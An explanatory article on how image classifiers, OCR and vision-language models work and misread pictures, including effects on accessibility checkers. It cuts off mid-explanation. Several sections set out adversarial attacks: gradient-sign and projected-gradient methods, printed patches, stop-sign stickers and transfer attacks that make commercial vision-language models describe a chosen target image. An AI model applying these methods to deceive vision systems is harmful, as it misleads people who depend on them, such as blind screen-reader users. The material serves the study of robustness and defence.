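# How Image Classifiers and Text Readers Misread Pictures, and What This Does to Accessibility Scores

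## How do image classifiers and text readers work?

Computer vision software turns pictures into words. Some programs name what a picture shows, others transcribe the writing in it, and newer systems do both and answer questions about the picture. Photo libraries, document archives and tools that describe images to blind people all depend on this software. All of it makes mistakes. A misreading is any wrong label or text that the software gives for an image, whatever the cause. Sometimes an attacker has altered the picture to cause the misreading, but often the cause is unintentional, such as a striped wall or a shop sign.

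### From pixels to a label

An image classifier takes an image and gives a score to each label in a list. The image is an array of numbers, with three per pixel for red, green and blue, normally whole numbers from 0 to 255. A common input size is 224 by 224 pixels, or 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. In a photo of a cat on a sofa, nothing in the array marks where the cat stops and the sofa begins, and moving the camera slightly changes nearly all the numbers even though the cat stays the same. Programmers therefore collect labelled pictures and adjust a model until its answers match the labels, instead of writing rules for recognising cats.

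The simplest such model multiplies every pixel value by a weight and adds up the results, with a separate set of weights for each label. *Image Classification* (Krishna, 2026), a University of Washington lecture, works through a toy picture of four pixels with the values 56, 231, 24 and 2. The weights for "cat" are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0, plus a constant of 1.1, so the cat score is 11.2 − 115.5 + 2.4 + 4.0 + 1.1 = −96.8. The other two scores are 437.9 for "dog" and 60.75 for "ship" (the slide shows 61.95 because it omits the constant), so the model labels the picture "dog".

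Weighing raw pixels works badly on real photographs, because a cat can appear anywhere in the frame and at any size. Modern classifiers therefore put many layers of computation between the pixels and the scores. In a convolutional network, each layer slides small filters across the output of the layer before it, and a filter gives a high number wherever its pattern occurs. Early filters tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones to textures and parts of objects, such as an eye or a wheel. These intermediate numbers are the image's features, and they are learned rather than chosen by a person. Training passes through the labelled pictures many times, adjusting the weights to reduce the error. It keeps a feature that helps to predict the label in those pictures, even if a person wouldn't count that feature as part of the object.

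*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Krizhevsky et al., described the network that made this approach standard. It had five convolutional layers and 60 million adjustable weights. After the network was trained on 1.3 million images with 1,000 possible labels, its top label was wrong for 39.7% of test images, and for 18.9% the right label was not among its top five. Later networks are far more accurate, but most still output one score per label.

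Raw scores are awkward to compare across images, so the last step usually converts them into shares that add up to 1. The function that does this is softmax. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the total:

p(label) = e^score(label) ÷ sum of e^score over all labels

The table shows it applied to three labels for one picture, before and after a small change moves two of the scores by 0.6 each.

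| Label | Score | e^score | Softmax | Score after the change | Softmax after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.66 | 1.4 | 0.40 |
| Dog | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.24 | 1.6 | 0.49 |
| Ship | 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.11 |

Software that acts on these numbers often applies a confidence threshold, a minimum share below which it gives no label. With a threshold of 0.5, it labels the first picture "cat" and gives the second no label. If the threshold is lowered to 0.4, it labels the second picture "dog".

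Because the shares must add up to 1 over the labels on the list, this classifier still describes a photograph of a teapot as some mixture of cat, dog and ship, and one of those labels may get a large share. A share of 0.66 also does not mean that the model is right 66 times in 100. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) points out that softmax outputs obey the rules of probability but are not guaranteed to match how often the model is correct. In its example, a network judging whether images contained a vehicle gave scores too close to 0 and 1. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) reports that such overconfidence is common, but also cites evidence that newer designs, especially those without convolutions, are among the best calibrated. A threshold removes only the errors to which the model gives a low score.

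### CLIP: labels written as captions

A conventional classifier can give only the labels it was built with, but CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, accepts any list of labels written in words. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 400 million images from the internet, each paired with its accompanying text, and described it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP has two networks, one that turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and one that turns text into an embedding of the same length. Each training step takes 32,768 pairs and adjusts both networks to bring each image's embedding closer in direction to that of its own text and further from those of the other 32,767 texts. Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings align, and is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

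To label a photograph, the user writes one caption per label, such as "A photo of a dog.", and CLIP compares the photograph's embedding with each caption's embedding. It multiplies the similarities by a fixed factor, learned in training and capped at 100, and passes them through softmax. If the similarities are 0.27 for the cat caption, 0.24 for the dog and 0.20 for the ship, and the factor is 100, softmax gives probabilities of about 0.95, 0.05 and 0.001, so a gap of only 0.03 in similarity becomes near certainty.

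On ImageNet, the standard test with 1,000 labels, this method reached 76.2% accuracy. That matched ResNet-50, a well-known conventional network, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled examples ResNet-50 had learned from. The wording of the captions also affects accuracy. The word "crane" alone, for example, doesn't give CLIP's text network enough information to distinguish the bird from the machine. Adding "A photo of a" to the labels raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points. Radford and colleagues also found that CLIP had learned some ability to read text in pictures without being trained specifically for it. This ability can lead CLIP to misclassify a picture that contains a misleading word.

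### Finding text and reading it

A classifier labels the whole image, while a detector marks regions within it, usually with boxes. A text detector marks regions that appear to contain text. One widely used design, from *Real-time Scene Text Detection with Differentiable Binarization* (2019), gives every pixel a probability of belonging to text, discards pixels below a cut-off, and draws boxes around the remaining patches.

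Users can change the cut-offs. In PaddleOCR, an open-source text reader from Baidu's PaddlePaddle team, one cut-off is the score above which a pixel counts as text, and another applies to the average score inside a box. In a sample run that PaddlePaddle published for one of its detectors, the first is 0.3 and the second is 0.6.

Optical character recognition (OCR) turns text in an image into characters, usually with a text detector followed by a separate recogniser. *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images* (Song and Shmatikov, 2018) describes the steps in Tesseract, a popular open-source reader. Tesseract first analyses the page layout to locate the text, then cuts each block into images of single lines and scales them to a standard form. For every three pixels of a line's width, a network assigns probabilities to 111 possible characters. A printed letter is usually wider than three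 pixels, so the raw output repeats characters. The network also has a "blank" symbol for slices where no new letter begins. The software merges neighbouring duplicates and then drops the blanks, so c, a, a, blank, t, t becomes "cat". In "book", a blank between the two o's stops the software from merging them.

Mistakes in the first stage carry over into the second. If the detector misses a line of text, the recogniser never receives it. If the detector boxes a patch of brickwork, the recogniser processes it as text, because it can output only characters. A cut-off on the recogniser's output could discard doubtful readings, but PaddlePaddle's sample run sets it to 0.0, which lets everything through.

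A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text, and it can read a page without a separate detection stage. *OCR in the Foundation Model Era* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the usual construction. An image encoder, often CLIP or a close relative, converts the picture into a sequence of visual tokens, which are lists of numbers that each carry information about part of the image. The version of CLIP that performed best cuts its input into squares 14 pixels wide, which makes 256 squares for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. A small network converts the tokens into input for the language model, which writes the text piece by piece, basing each piece on the image and on what it has already written.

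Image resolution limits the detail an encoder can capture. Early encoders took images of 224 to 384 pixels, at which small print may be lost. Current systems accept larger images or cut the page into tiles. Many also combine the two designs, using a layout stage to find the regions and a vision-language model to read each one.

The language model has a great deal of statistical knowledge about which letters and words go together. This helps it read a smudged word in an ordinary sentence, but leads to errors when the text is unusual or the page is badly degraded. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026) argues that benchmarks made of clean modern documents may partly reward this knowledge instead of accurate reading of what is on the page.

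In *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026) tried to separate reading the letters from guessing them through knowledge of language. They altered words before rendering the page as an image. Where the image showed "ayreadl", the model DeepSeek-OCR wrote "already". The team then replaced all the words with random letters, so knowledge of language couldn't help. PaddleOCR, which has a separate detector and recogniser, lost 4.9 percentage points of precision. Most models that go straight from image to text lost between 40 and 60 points. But MinerU, which also has two stages, scored under 10% because its detector drew one box around the entire page.

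The difference between conventional text readers and vision-language models is partly one of degree, since a conventional reader that works along a whole line also learns some spelling patterns from its training text. When *Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026) scrambled characters in Ancient Greek and Arabic text, error rates rose by about 3 to 6 points for conventional readers and 11 to 42 for vision-language models. On real scans of old books, the two groups overlapped in accuracy, and on the Greek pages the best of each had the same median error rate, 4.1% of characters.

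### Counting the errors

A false positive is a report of something that is absent, and a false negative is a failure to report something that is present. If a text detector runs on 200 photographs, 50 of which contain text, reporting text in any of the 150 photographs without it is a false positive, and failing to report text in any of the other 50 is a false negative.

| | Detector reports text | Detector reports none |
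|---|---|---|
| Text present (50) | 40 true positives | 10 false negatives |
| No text present (150) | 20 false positives | 130 true negatives |

Precision is the share of reports that are correct, here 40 out of 60, or 67%. Recall is the share of real cases that the detector found, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. Raising the confidence threshold usually improves precision and lowers recall, because the detector then makes fewer reports, both correct and incorrect.

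Precision also depends on what share of the pictures contain text. If the same detector, with the same error rates, processes a collection where only 5 of 200 photographs contain text, it will find 4 of them and raise about 26 false alarms, so its precision drops to 13%. Precision measured on scanned documents is therefore a poor guide to precision on a website full of holiday photographs.

Published tests of text detectors often combine the two measures into their harmonic mean, which is twice their product divided by their sum, or 73% for the table above. *PP-OCRv6* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 86.2% on Baidu's own test set for the newest PaddleOCR system, ahead of much larger vision-language models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which both now have successors. The benchmark is the developer's own, but the result fits how the systems are trained, since a text detector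 trains directly on locations, while a general vision-language model mainly learns to produce text.

### Where accessibility comes in

Alt text is a written description attached to an image for people who cannot see it. Screen readers, the programs many blind people use to hear a page, read it aloud in place of the image. Most accessibility laws and checkers refer to the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), a standard that covers alt text and much else, such as the contrast between text and its background. An accessibility checker is software that tests pages, files or apps against rules drawn from WCAG, and some checkers compute a score from the rules passed and failed. If a checker relies on vision software to decide whether an image contains text, a false positive can make it report a fault that doesn't exist, and a false negative can make it pass a page that should fail.

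### Four causes of misreading

Image classifiers and text readers can go wrong at different points. Someone who has a copy of a model can compute a change to the pixels, called an adversarial perturbation, that makes the model rank a chosen wrong answer first. The change is usually too small to notice. Song and Shmatikov used this technique to make Tesseract replace words with their opposites. An ordinary object or texture can also cause an error by accident if it contains features that the model learned to associate with another label, or strokes that a text detector scores as writing. A model that has learned to read, such as CLIP, can label an object according to a word stuck to it rather than what the object is. A text reader with a strong language model may guess words that fit the sentence but that the pixels do not support.

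The output rarely shows which of these happened. A stray "exit" in a transcript could come from a perturbed image, a pattern of window frames, a real sign in the background or a guess from context, and a fix for one may not work for the others. Raising the detector's threshold might stop it from mistaking window frames for text, but it would still detect the real sign.

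## How is an image altered to force a wrong label?

Szegedy and colleagues described the effect of adversarial perturbations in 2013 and called the altered images adversarial examples. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) summarises the 2013 findings. A standard optimisation routine reliably produced such images, and people could not tell the altered ImageNet images from the originals. Networks with different designs, or trained on different pictures, often misclassified the same altered image.

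*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes how Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change to a picture that would make a classifier return a label they had chosen in advance. They measured the change by the squared distance between the old and new images. The requirement that the classifier return the chosen label is hard to handle directly, so they minimised a weighted sum of the distance and a penalty for not getting that label, and searched for the weighting that gave the smallest successful change. Much of the later work fixes the size of the change first and then looks for the most damaging one.

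### A limit on every pixel

A threat model states what an attacker may change, what the attacker knows about the model and which outcomes count as success. In a very common threat model, the attacker may alter every pixel value, but none by more than a limit called ε (epsilon). Software usually rescales pixel values from 0–255 to 0–1, so papers often write the limit as a fraction. With ε = 8/255, each value can rise or fall by at most 8 on the original 0–255 scale.

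Without a limit on how far each value can move, forcing a wrong label would be trivial. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who can move every value by more than half the range can turn any picture into a uniform grey. But the limit, ε, only roughly tracks what people notice. Sliding a photograph one pixel sideways leaves it looking the same, yet changes many of its values by far more than 8 steps.

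The attacker also needs a measure of how wrong the model is. Training already uses one, the loss, which is low when the model gives the right label a large share and high when it doesn't. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the right label's softmax share. When the cat's share fell from 0.66 to 0.40 in the earlier example, this loss rose from about 0.4 to 0.9. The attacker's problem is then:

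maximise L(θ, x + d, y), subject to −ε ≤ dᵢ ≤ ε for every i

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the model's weights, and d the change to the image, with one entry dᵢ for each pixel value. Training adjusts θ to lower the loss, but the attacker raises it by changing the image and leaves θ fixed.

### How tiny changes add up

The linear score from the earlier four-pixel example, a weighted sum of pixel values, shows how a small ε can be enough. Changing the image by d changes this score by w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … over all the pixel values. To raise the score as far as the limit allows, the attacker adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative. Every term is then positive. If there are n pixel values and the weights have average size m, the score rises by ε × m × n.

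Take a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values. Let every weight be either 0.01 or −0.01, and let ε be 2/255, or about 0.0078. Changing one value moves the score by less than 0.0001. Changing all of them in the right directions moves it by

150,528 × 0.01 × 2/255 ≈ 11.8

If the attacker picks the directions at random instead, most of the changes cancel out. The typical size of the sum grows with the square root of the number of terms. That square root is about 388 here, so the score typically moves by only 388 × 0.01 × 2/255 ≈ 0.03.

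In the earlier table, the label "ship" had a score of 0.1 and a share of 0.10. Adding 11.8 to that score would raise its share above 0.999, while adding 0.03 would barely change it. (In a real picture the total would be somewhat lower, because fully black or white pixels can move in only one direction.) Random noise of this size therefore has almost no effect on such a model, so an unintended misreading usually has another cause.

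### The fast gradient sign method

A deep network has no single weight for each pixel, but the gradient of the loss can take its place. The gradient lists how fast the loss rises as each pixel value increases. Training computes gradients for the model's weights, and the same procedure, backpropagation, can compute them for the pixels. If g is the gradient at the original image, then for a small change

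L(θ, x + d, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + g₁d₁ + g₂d₂ + …

The added terms have the same form as the linear score, with g in place of the weights. The same reasoning therefore gives the best change within the limit:

d = ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient, and "sign" replaces each of its entries with +1 or −1 (or 0 if the entry is zero). Goodfellow and colleagues called this the fast gradient sign method. It is fast because it needs only one gradient calculation per image. They also argued that networks are vulnerable mainly because they behave almost linearly.

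The best-known example from Goodfellow and colleagues is a photograph of a panda. The network GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" after a change with ε = 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can record. They also tested the method on whole datasets, including MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, where they used ε = 0.25 on the 0–1 scale. A simple softmax classifier got 99.9% of the altered images wrong. A deeper network got 89.4% wrong and averaged 97.6% confidence in its wrong answers. A change of a quarter of the range is easy to see, but the digits are almost pure black and white, and people can still read them.

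The formula is exact for a linear model. One such model, trained to distinguish 3s from 7s, misclassified 1.6% of the original digits and 99% of the altered ones.

With a deep network, the approximation becomes less accurate as the change grows. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, reports the method's error rate on ImageNet as about 63 to 69% for limits from 2 to 32 steps out of 255. Making the limit 16 times larger helped the attacker very little, probably because the gradient describes the loss only close to the original image.

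### Repeating the step

Projected gradient descent deals with this by taking many small steps and recalculating the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

The step size α is smaller than ε. The "clip" operation moves any pixel value that has passed the limit back to it, with the limit measured from the original image, not from the previous step. Suppose a pixel value starts at 120 and ε is 8. The value can vary between 112 and 128, and if an update takes it to 130, clipping returns it to 128. The attack often begins from a random point within the limit, and the attacker can run it several times from different starting points.

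Mądry and colleagues compared the two methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with ten labels. They had trained their network to resist attacks, and it labelled 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. With ε = 8/255, the single-step method cut accuracy to 56.1%, seven steps cut it to 50.0%, and 20 steps cut it to 45.8%. A test that uses only the single-step method can therefore make a model look safer than it is.

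Mądry and colleagues also checked whether they were missing a better attack. For each of several images, they started the procedure from 100,000 random points within the limit. The runs ended at many different altered images, but with very similar losses. They concluded that other attacks that rely on gradients were unlikely to do much better, though they could not rule out a few isolated changes that are far more damaging.

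### Choosing the wrong label

An untargeted attack raises the loss for the right label and succeeds if the model gives any other label. A targeted attack aims for a particular wrong label t. It lowers the loss for that label, so the sign in the formula flips:

d = −ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, t))

Targeted attacks are usually harder than untargeted ones. ImageNet's 1,000 labels include many breeds of dog, so an untargeted attack on a photograph of a terrier succeeds if the model labels it as a similar breed. A targeted attack might have to make the model label it "toaster". Success rates for the two kinds of attack are therefore not comparable.

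### Attacks without access to the model

All these methods use the model's weights to compute the gradient, so they are called white-box attacks. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the weights, as with most commercial models.

One black-box approach depends on transfer, the tendency of an altered image to fool models other than the one it was made for. The attacker computes the change on a freely available model, called a surrogate, and shows the image to the real target. How well this works depends on how similar the two models are. When Mądry and colleagues attacked their CIFAR-10 network with seven steps computed on the network itself, its accuracy fell to 50.0%. When they computed the steps on a separately trained copy, the network's accuracy was 64.2%. With a copy that had the same design but ordinary training, it was 86.0%, almost as high as with no attack.

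If the target model returns its scores, an attacker can instead alter the image slightly, measure how the scores change and estimate the gradient from that. Testing one color value at a time would take more than 150,000 queries for a single step on a 224-by-224 image, so practical attacks change many values at once. Chatbots usually return only text, which gives the attacker much less information.

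Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, combined transfer with text answers. They covered part of each picture with a grey square, in 40 positions, and gave the target model three prompts about each version. Including one query about the intact picture, this took 121 queries per picture. The answers showed which regions mattered most to the model. The attack then used eight open image encoders to compute a change to the picture, concentrated in those regions.

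The attack aimed to make the target describe a different, chosen picture. A second model rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and 0.3 or more counted as success. With ε = 16/255, the attack succeeded on 97% of 100 image pairs for GPT-5, 85% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 70% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When an open model answered the 121 queries in place of the target, the rates were 93%, 81% and 64%. Most of the success therefore required no queries to the target. The remaining difference of 4 to 6 points could be chance, since there were only 100 pairs.

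### Printed patches

Someone who puts an object in front of a camera cannot control every pixel of the photograph. The camera's distance and angle vary, the light changes, and a printer may not reproduce subtle differences in colour. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) therefore dropped the requirement that the change be small. Their attack uses a patch that covers only part of the scene but can contain any colours. They noted that many systems run without anyone checking each image, and that a person who noticed the patch might take it for art.

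The attacker doesn't know in advance where the patch will appear or what will be around it, so the optimisation has to cover many possibilities. The procedure repeatedly pastes the patch into different photographs at random positions, sizes and angles, and adjusts it to raise the average log-probability of the target label:

maximise, over patches p, the average of log P(t | x with p at location l, transformed by r)

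The average covers images x, locations l and transformations r such as scaling and rotation, so a patch that works only on one background or at one angle scores badly.

In one demonstration, the classifier VGG16 labelled a photograph of a table with a banana on it "banana" with 97% confidence. After researchers placed a printed sticker on the table, VGG16 labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. The researchers also designed a patch using four networks and tested it on a fifth. This patch had to cover more of the image to work reliably, but it was still far more effective than a pasted photograph of a real toaster. A printed patch also worked to some extent on another company's phone app, but only if it filled a large part of the picture.

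Patches made for classifiers can also affect models that write captions. *Wearable Logo, Silent Hijack* (2026) reports an experiment with logo-like patches designed to mislead image classifiers. With no further adjustment to the patches, vision-language models including LLaVA and BLIP-2 mentioned the attacker's chosen object in about 30% of captions for ordinary images and 41% for infrared ones. These models are several years old, and most use a CLIP image encoder.

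### The dispute over stop signs

In 2017, Evtimov and colleagues altered stop signs so that classifiers mislabelled them, either by covering the whole sign with a poster or by adding a few stickers. The classifiers received pictures cropped to the sign. A car's software first has to find the sign in a wider scene, and it was not clear that the altered signs would fool the detector that does this.

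In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran two widely used detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the same images and videos. Both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones. Lu and colleagues argued that cropping and resizing had removed most of the variation in distance and angle. A detector also draws its boxes imprecisely, so the pattern lands in a different part of the box each time, and YOLO uses information from outside the box. They claimed only that nobody had shown a detector could be fooled, not that it was impossible.

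*Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) was a response, a year later, from the team behind the signs. It describes a new attack on YOLO v2, a detector that divides a picture into a 19-by-19 grid and predicts five boxes per cell, 1,805 in all. The attack was optimised to lower the highest stop-sign probability in any box while varying the sign's position, size and perspective. Outdoors, YOLO v2 missed the sign in 72.5% of video frames with the poster and 63.5% with the stickers. The poster, though made to fool YOLO v2, also worked on Faster R-CNN, which missed the sign in 85.9% of frames in the laboratory but only 40.2% outdoors. In a preliminary experiment, stickers made a detector report stop signs that weren't there.

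These results answered the main objection, but the changes were large enough to see, as were those in *ShapeShifter* (2018), which also attacked Faster R-CNN. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) questions whether anyone would go to this trouble, since an attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down.

Tests on commercial cars have had mixed results. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes printed signs that consistently fooled one car's recognition system in real driving. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) covers a wider range of commercial systems and reports that some published attacks worked every time against particular functions, but that attacks succeeded much less often overall than expected. One likely reason is that many of these systems remember a sign once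 they have detected it, so hiding the sign in some frames may not be enough.

### Attacks on current vision-language models

A vision-language model answers in free text, so the attacker has no fixed list of labels to choose from. Recent attacks use a target image instead. They alter the source picture, within the limit ε, until several open image encoders give it nearly the same embedding as the target:

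maximise the average of sim(Eₘ(x + d), Eₘ(x_target)) over encoders m

Here Eₘ is an encoder and "sim" is usually cosine similarity. The attacker hopes the change transfers to the commercial model. The surrogates normally include versions of CLIP, which many vision-language models use as their encoder.

Two teams tested such attacks on recent commercial models in late 2026. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) took 300 gradient steps per image, using five surrogate encoders. They also varied the image's brightness and colour balance during the attack so the change would depend less on any one encoder. In *Beyond Random Starts*, Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to propose a good starting change, which an existing attack then refined.

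Both teams asked the commercial model to caption the altered image and the target image, and had another model rate the captions' similarity from 0 to 1. A rating of at least 0.5 counted as success. The table adds Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's figures, recalculated for that stricter threshold. All the attacks used ε = 16/255.

| Model | Test | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Shahgir and colleagues | 36.8% |
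| Claude Opus 5.5 | Shahgir and colleagues | 72.1% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Shahgir and colleagues | 50.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Jia and colleagues | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Jia and colleagues | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Jia and colleagues | 81.2% |
| GPT-5 | Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy | 69% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy | 31% |

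These rates count only targeted successes, not captions that were wrong in some other way, so the models may have misdescribed a larger share of the altered images.

The table does not show that newer models are safer, because the teams used different attacks and pictures, and both affect the success rate. On GPT-5.6 Sol, the attack by Jia and colleagues succeeded on 61.4% of pairs, while an older method called M-Attack-v2 succeeded on 32.3% of the same pairs. When Shahgir and colleagues switched from ImageNet photographs to ObjectNet photographs, their success rate on GPT-6.1 Sol fell from 36.8% to 17.3%.

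The limit of 16/255 is eight times the one in the linear example, and smaller limits make these attacks much weaker. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy measured this with their looser threshold of 0.3:

| Limit ε | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 97% | 85% | 70% |
| 8/255 | 82% | 46% | 5% or less |
| 4/255 | 26% | 11% | 1% |

Shahgir and colleagues saw a similar fall on six open models, where an attack's average success rate dropped from 61.6% at 16/255 to 22.5% at 8/255. The panda image needed a change of only about one step, but the researchers who altered it had GoogLeNet's weights.

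Reported success rates also depend heavily on how success is defined. Raising the similarity threshold from 0.3 to 0.8 cuts Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's success rate against GPT-5 from 97% to 28%. People who checked 300 of the outputs agreed with the verdicts at the 0.3 threshold 93.7% of the time. Differences in the threshold can't explain every disagreement between papers. M-Attack, a method from 2025, succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 9% of pairs in Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's test and 42.5% in Jia and colleagues' test, even though the second test had the stricter threshold. The teams used different sets of surrogates, which may explain some of the gap.

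The same attack can also have very different success rates on different models. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) reports targeted success above 45% on the small open model Granite-Vision-3.2-2B at larger limits, but only around 2% on Phi-3.5-Vision at any limit.

Pictures on websites have often gone through JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, but compression did little to stop the attack when Jia and colleagues tested it on 100 image pairs with six commercial models. At a quality setting of 75, it reduced the average success rate from 85.5% to 80.3%.

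## Why do such small changes work, and can they be stopped?

The earlier arithmetic shows how 150,528 tiny changes can shift a score a lot. But it takes the model's weights as given, so it does not explain why training produces weights that are so easy to exploit, or why a change computed on one network often fools another. Researchers have proposed three main explanations: small linear effects that add up, patterns in the pictures that are useful but fragile, and interference between features that share space inside the network. These explanations overlap, and more than one may apply to the same attack.

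### Small effects that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the problem to linearity. Designers build networks largely from components that respond in straight lines, because these are easier to train. The most common, the ReLU, passes on positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If a network's scores change almost in proportion to its pixels, they should follow nearly straight lines as the step along the signs of the gradient grows, and Goodfellow and colleagues found that they did.

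Another test used a radial basis function network, a strongly nonlinear model that gives a label a high score only when a picture is close to a stored template. With ε = 0.25, it got 55.4% of the altered digits wrong, compared with 99.9% for the simple softmax classifier, and its average confidence in the wrong answers was only 1.2%. However, such models are hard to train on complicated pictures.

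Linearity can't be the whole cause. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist attacks had the same kinds of layers and took in the same number of pixels as an ordinary one. The two differed in their weights, which depend on the training objective.

### Patterns that are useful but fragile

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that ordinary training rewards this sensitivity. Photographs contain faint patterns that people don't notice but that help predict the label, and a model trained only for accuracy will use them.

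Their definitions cover a problem with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns a picture into a number, scaled so that its average over all pictures is zero. The feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

average of y · f(x) > 0

It is robustly useful if it still agrees on average after an attacker has made the worst permitted change d to each picture:

average of [ minimum over d of y · f(x + d) ] > 0

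A non-robust feature passes the first test and fails the second.

A made-up example shows why a model would use such features. Suppose a model must tell cats from dogs, and the shape of the ears gives the right label for 90% of pictures. No permitted change affects the ears. The pictures also contain 10,000 faint patterns, each with a value of +0.03 for cats or −0.03 for dogs, plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The sign of a single pattern gives the right label only about 51% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 keeps the 0.03 signal but shrinks the noise's standard deviation to 0.01, so the sign of the average gives the right label for 99.9% of pictures.

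An attacker who shifts every pattern by 0.06 towards the wrong label puts the average three standard deviations on the wrong side, and accuracy falls to about 0.1%. Each shift is tiny compared with the noise in the pattern, but the shifts add up, as the linear explanation describes. The model was vulnerable because it relied on the patterns, which it used because they made it more accurate. A model that used only the ears would score 90% with or without the attack.

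Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real pictures contain such patterns by training a network on pictures that looked mislabelled:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training picture they chose a new label, then ran a targeted attack until the classifier gave that label.
3. They stored the altered picture with the new label. A picture that still looked like a frog might now carry the label "truck".
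4. They trained a new network from scratch on the altered pictures and tested it on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

On both CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet, the new network did far better than guessing, which is right 10% of the time with ten labels. If the attack had exploited only quirks of the first classifier, the new network should have done no better than guessing.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures | Accuracy on ordinary pictures, reduced ImageNet |
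|---|---|---|
| Original pictures, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked pictures, new labels at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked pictures, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed rule is the harder test. Under it, every cat might be labeled "dog" and every dog "horse", so the visible shapes are consistently paired with the wrong label. A network that learned from those shapes would call an ordinary cat a dog and score close to zero. The network scored 43.7%, so it must have learned mostly from what the attack added.

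Ilyas and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, trying to remove the fragile patterns from the training pictures. For each training picture, they adjusted an unrelated picture until an attack-resistant model's last internal layer responded to it almost as it did to the training picture. A network trained in the ordinary way on the adjusted pictures was accurate on the original test set and resisted attacks fairly well. When they made the pictures with an ordinary model instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no resistance. Both networks were trained the same way, so the difference in resistance came from the pictures.

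The explanation also predicts that attacks will transfer between networks, because networks trained on similar pictures should pick up similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled pictures. The designs that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by attacks computed on a ResNet-50.

Critics have found two gaps in the explanation by Ilyas and colleagues. Gabriel Goh showed that some information about visible shapes leaks into the randomly relabelled set, but this accounts for only a small part of the accuracy. Leakage can't explain the result with the fixed rule, where the shapes point to the wrong label. Preetum Nakkiran built attacks that don't use fragile patterns, and a network trained on the resulting pictures learns nothing useful about ordinary ones. Ilyas and colleagues accept that some attacks may have other causes. Their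 explanation also doesn't cover how a network stores the patterns.

### More features than dimensions

Superposition is a proposed explanation of how a network stores more features than it has dimensions. Dimensions are the fixed number of values that a network layer outputs, and each feature corresponds to a direction in that space. There can only be as many directions at right angles to one another as there are dimensions, so a network that stores more features than that uses directions that partly overlap. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) notes that ResNet-18, for example, computes 1,000 ImageNet label scores from 512 values. The overlap normally does little harm because only a few features are active in any one picture.

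Take three features, "fur", "wheels" and "feathers", in a layer with two dimensions. Spacing the directions evenly puts them 120 degrees apart:

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), v₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

If the features are present with strengths a₁, a₂ and a₃, the layer outputs h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃. The next layer reads feature j by multiplying h by vⱼ and adding up, which gives

reading of feature j = aⱼ + sum over the other features i of aᵢ(vⱼ · vᵢ)

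The sum is the interference. Every product vⱼ · vᵢ here is −0.5, so each feature lowers the readings of the other two by half its own strength.

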